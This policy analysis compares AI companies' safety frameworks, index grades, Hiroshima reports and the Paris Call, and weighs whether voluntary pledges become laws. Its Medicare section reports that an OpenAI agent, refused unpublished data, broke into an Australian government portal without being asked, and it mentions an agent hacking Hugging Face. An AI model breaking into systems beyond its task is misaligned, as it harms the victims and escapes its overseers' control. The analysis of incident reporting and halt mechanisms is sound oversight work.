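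In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents for SaferAI, a group that later endorsed the Paris Call. They used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that covered how a company finds, measures and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. Two researchers scored each document from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and two others checked the results. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

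The median score was 18%. A low score against airline standards is unsurprising, because airlines developed their practices over decades and AI companies have had only a few years. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already do. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

These scores measure what companies wrote, and their conduct can be worse. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests, although it promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded limits on hacking ability that xAI had set in an earlier draft of the framework. A month after releasing the model, xAI left those limits out of the final version. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%, so the ranking deserves some caution.

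The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, focuses more on company behaviour. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and company answers up to 3 June. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but it left the grades to the experts.

| Company | Made the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Framework score, 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 | Filed a Hiroshima report | Signed the Paris Call |
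|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% | C | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% | D+ | No | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | No | – | D- | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | – | D- | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% | F | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | – | F | No | No |
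| Mistral AI | Yes | No | – | F | No | Yes |

Among the weaker companies, signing at Seoul made no obvious difference. Z.ai, xAI and Mistral signed and Alibaba did not, but Alibaba's grade is the same as Z.ai's and higher than the other two companies' grades. The top companies' scores have barely changed. Anthropic's average went from 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, to 2.66 the following July, and OpenAI's went from 2.31 to 2.28. The July edition added indicators on safety incidents and military work, so such small changes mean little.

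Mistral's record gives some reason to doubt the Paris Call. The company signed this new set of promises when it had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul, more than a year after the deadline.

The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model has fared worst. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dates from February 2026, and the company has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that Anthropic revised the policy without consulting governments, safety researchers or the people it affects.

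Companies sometimes pause, as OpenAI says it did in September. But OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and resume, which is less than companies promised in the Seoul text.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima Process is less demanding for companies. Since February 2025, they have been able to fill in a questionnaire on seven subjects, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD publishes the answers in full, which makes companies easier to compare and allows critics to quote what they said.

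Six of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index are based in G7 countries. Of these, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed substantial reports under the G7's questionnaire scheme, while Meta, xAI and Mistral filed nothing. The G7 updated the scheme in May 2026, but the index cites reports from 2025, and its evidence collection ended on 3 June, too soon to tell whether the update attracted new participants.

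A company can also publish a report and still lack a basic safeguard. OpenAI had filed one, but in the institute's spring 2026 survey it said it had no written requirement of its own to notify any external body of a serious incident. Some laws already required it to do so. By the time the index came out in July, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system.

### The Medicare breach

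On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

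OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 29 days later, the company reported a "security vulnerability" that a model had found and used, in an email to the public tip-off inbox of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Nobody read the email for about a day and a half, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

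The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI didn't write to anyone for the first 83 of those days, though the government was slow as well. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days, but its delay over the next 29 is harder to excuse.

Sources disagree about the date of the breach. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 July. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) says OpenAI waited nearly three months, which fits a breach in June. The agent got in before dawn in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so "July" is probably a mistake.

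The government said the agent had reached no personal information, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive". Marles was more concerned that nobody had asked the agent to break in. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had noticed nothing.

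### What the law would have required

American state laws set deadlines much shorter than 29 days. The count in the table starts on 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have discovered the breach.

| Rule | Time allowed | Last day to report | Does it cover a breach like this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August | Probably not |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days | 27 August | Probably not |
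| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 14 to 27 August | Doubtful, since the victim was outside the EU |
| Paris Call | "Timely" | None | Yes |

OpenAI probably broke neither New York's nor California's reporting law, although it would have missed New York's deadline by 26 days and California's by 14 if either had applied. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, both laws require reports only of "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the fourth is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that steals some spending figures from a foreign government fits none of these well. Even if a report had been required, it would have gone to American officials, who would not have had to pass it on to Canberra.

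California's deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer discovers it, so a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time. OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until well after others had contained it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. New York partly fixes this by also starting the deadline when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, but that doesn't help if the developer isn't monitoring its agents.

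The Paris Call has the opposite weakness. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories see value in sharing news of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", which would include the Medicare breach, and of other warning signs. But they set no deadline and did not say whether the developer should tell its own government or the victim's, so OpenAI could have sent the same email on the same day without breaking its pledge.

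A government could combine the two by applying New York's 72-hour deadline to the wider range of incidents in the Paris Call and requiring developers to tell the victim's government. Under such a rule, Australia would have heard about this incident by 15 August.

### Do pledges delay laws or become laws?

Companies can use public promises to argue that lawmakers no longer need to act, and busy ministers may readily agree. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial behavior or what the companies said about legislation. American companies made safety promises at the White House in July 2023, but three years later states, rather than Congress, had imposed the main US legal duties on frontier developers.

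This is weak evidence that the promises caused the delay, because Congress is slow to regulate technology anyway. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. He could easily have cited the Seoul commitments, made four months earlier, to justify the veto. Instead, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost.

A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The law supports the more hopeful view that promises can become legal requirements, because it makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework, as they had promised to do in Seoul. They can be fined up to $1 million for breaking their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The earlier promises probably made the law easier to pass, since companies that had already published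 frameworks could hardly argue that doing so was impossible.

The law also seems to have improved the frameworks. As American and European deadlines approached, the five companies in the index that had frameworks published fuller versions. California made it mandatory to publish a framework, but it did not make it illegal to release a model whose risks the developer considers intolerable, so the promise to stop in that case is still voluntary.

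Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vaguer ones. Anthropic loosened its policy a month after SB 53 took effect, but competition is a more likely cause than the threat of fines. Anthropic has a separate document for legal compliance, and several developers have linked their pause pledges to what rivals do.

Some of the lawmakers behind these laws also want more voluntary promises. On 3 September, five sponsors from New York, Illinois and California asked AI companies to negotiate a framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They expected the technology to move faster than governments could, but they did not see the framework "as a replacement for robust actions" by governments.

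On balance, voluntary pledges seem able to become laws, but California is the only clear case. The EU's AI Act is not a clear case because the EU had proposed it three years before the Seoul summit.

Australia may soon provide a better test of whether voluntary pledges replace laws or prepare the way for them. Its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and in September OpenAI announced its own scheme for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. The pledge will be serving as a substitute for law if OpenAI tells the Australian parliament that the scheme makes a reporting law unnecessary, and will have prepared the way for one if the company accepts similar terms in a statute, with a deadline and a fine.

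Comparing countries would also help. Australia signed the September Call but was not on the Dutch list of Paris signatories. If it passes a reporting law before Britain, Canada and Japan, which did sign in Paris, then a breach probably does more to produce laws than companies' promises do. If the Paris signatories pass laws first and borrow the Call's wording, its supporters will have a good case that it influenced those laws.

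### Which Paris promises go beyond existing law

Several of the promises add little to what the large American signatories are already required to do or have agreed to elsewhere. California already requires them to publish information about their models' risks. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have signed, is firmer on outside evaluation than the Paris Call, which commits companies to it only "where appropriate". OpenAI and Anthropic also belong to an industry agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Its organisers said in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which companies had shared it or what it was.

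The whistleblower promise is partly new. California already protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on the investigation. The governments in Paris also promised channels for people outside the companies and for reports about systemic risks in general. Mistral has the most to do to meet its side of the promise. It scored 0.5 out of 10 for its whistleblowing policy in the July index, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic and 5.4 for OpenAI.

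The shared public repository and the standard format for test results also go further than SB 53, which lets each developer report in its own way. The wider definition of incidents goes further too, though the signatories only recognised its value.

For Synthesia and Black Forest Labs, almost everything in the Call goes beyond American frontier law, because those laws target much larger developers.

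The most important addition is the promise of mechanisms that can halt a model during training and internal use. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, but SB 53 contains no such duty. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and has now promised something similar in Paris. This promise is also one of the easier ones to check. A government could ask OpenAI or Anthropic to stop a training run and every internal agent using the model while independent observers watch, and publish how long it took.
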